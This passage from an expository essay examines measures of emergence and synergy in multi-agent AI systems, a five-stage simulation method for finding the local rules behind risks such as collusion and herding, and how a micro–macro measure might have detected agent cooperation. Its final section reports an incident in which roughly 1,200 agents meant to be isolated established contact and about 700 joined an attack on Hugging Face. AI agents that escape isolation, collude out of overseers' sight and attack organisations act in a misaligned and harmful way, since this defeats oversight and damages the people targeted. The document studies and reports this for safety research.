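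The guessing game illustrates their point. The others prompt would look like a great success if judged by triplets alone, and only the comparison with pairs suggested otherwise. But the game also supports the critics, because that comparison subtracts one mutual information from another and requires no decomposition or redundancy formula. The concepts of redundancy and synergy helped to interpret the result.

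The criterion also fits some capabilities poorly. In the door-code example, it would count the pair that adds two numbers to get the code but not the pair that joins two halves of it, although both pairs can open the door.

Riedl and Rosas recommend that researchers make their claims easier to check by reporting their choice of parts, target, time step and redundancy formula, and by trying at least one alternative for most of these. They also recommend testing the software on small systems with known answers, such as XOR, and ruling out other explanations, such as shared cues and persistence. Following this advice would answer many of the doubts about the guessing game.

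One of their warnings is less helpful. They say that a positive Ψ reflects the macro-level variable rather than synergy if the agents' separate terms are close to zero. This rule would rightly exclude the day of the week, but it would also exclude the parity of ten agents, a standard example of synergy. And it would not exclude the mean of the ten agents that never interact, because their separate terms add up to 0.61 bits.

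### Finding the rules that suffice

A designer cannot tell from a high Ψ what to change in a group. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that neither lists of multi-agent risks nor studies that only observe agents show which local rules are sufficient to produce a harmful pattern. The relevant rules, all of which designers can change, include who can see whose messages, whether agents act in turn or all at once, and how much they remember.

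Pierucci and colleagues propose five stages:

1. Choose a risk, such as collusion.
2. Propose a set of local rules and conditions that might produce it.
3. Run agents under those rules, and vary the rules to see when the pattern appears.
4. Test remedies in the same environment.
5. Compare the results with agents in real use.

The approach comes from social scientists who simulate societies. Joshua Epstein, one of its pioneers, held that explaining how a pattern emerges requires producing it in a simulation from rules for individuals. This view is close to Bedau's weak emergence, but Pierucci and colleagues want to know which parts of the simulation matter.

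One experiment examined herding, in which agents converge on the same choices because of what others have chosen. Agents browsed a feed of 48 news items and decided which to endorse. The researchers reshuffled the feed on every visit and varied whether agents could see earlier endorsements. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few items. Visible endorsements affected their choices only among those items, and many endorsements had no more effect than a few.

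Position explains more than popularity here, but it makes agents converge only if the feed ranks items the same way for everyone. Suppose that every agent endorses the top three items. If they all see the same order, the same three items receive all the endorsements. If the order is random for each agent, each agent has a 3 in 48 chance of endorsing any given item, and no item stands out. A designer could therefore prevent this convergence by varying the order. Agents that see the same order would converge without influencing one another, so a test for herding needs a baseline in which agents see the same ranking but no endorsements.

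The same approach could settle how much of Ashery and colleagues' result comes from single agents. An agent that chooses between two letters and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories, including the empty one. A researcher could test one agent on each memory, record how often it chooses each letter, and simulate a population from that table. If the simulated population had the same bias as the real one, the agents' individual responses would be enough to explain it. They might not be the only explanation, because different rules can produce the same pattern, so Pierucci and colleagues also require evidence that the proposed process operates in the real system.

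### Agents that made contact

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outside investigators reconstructed what happened from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They concluded that the agents under investigation had reached milestones that none could have reached alone. They could see this without calculating Ψ because the agents had written down their plans. Detecting the cooperation with a micro–macro measure would have required records of all the agents on a common clock, a way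 to reduce their long transcripts to a few states, and a macro-level variable chosen in advance, such as the share of agents working towards the same end. It would also have required a baseline of similar agents that had no contact, since agents with similar instructions and tasks may act alike without communicating. To give a warning in time, someone would have had to calculate the measure while the agents were still running.
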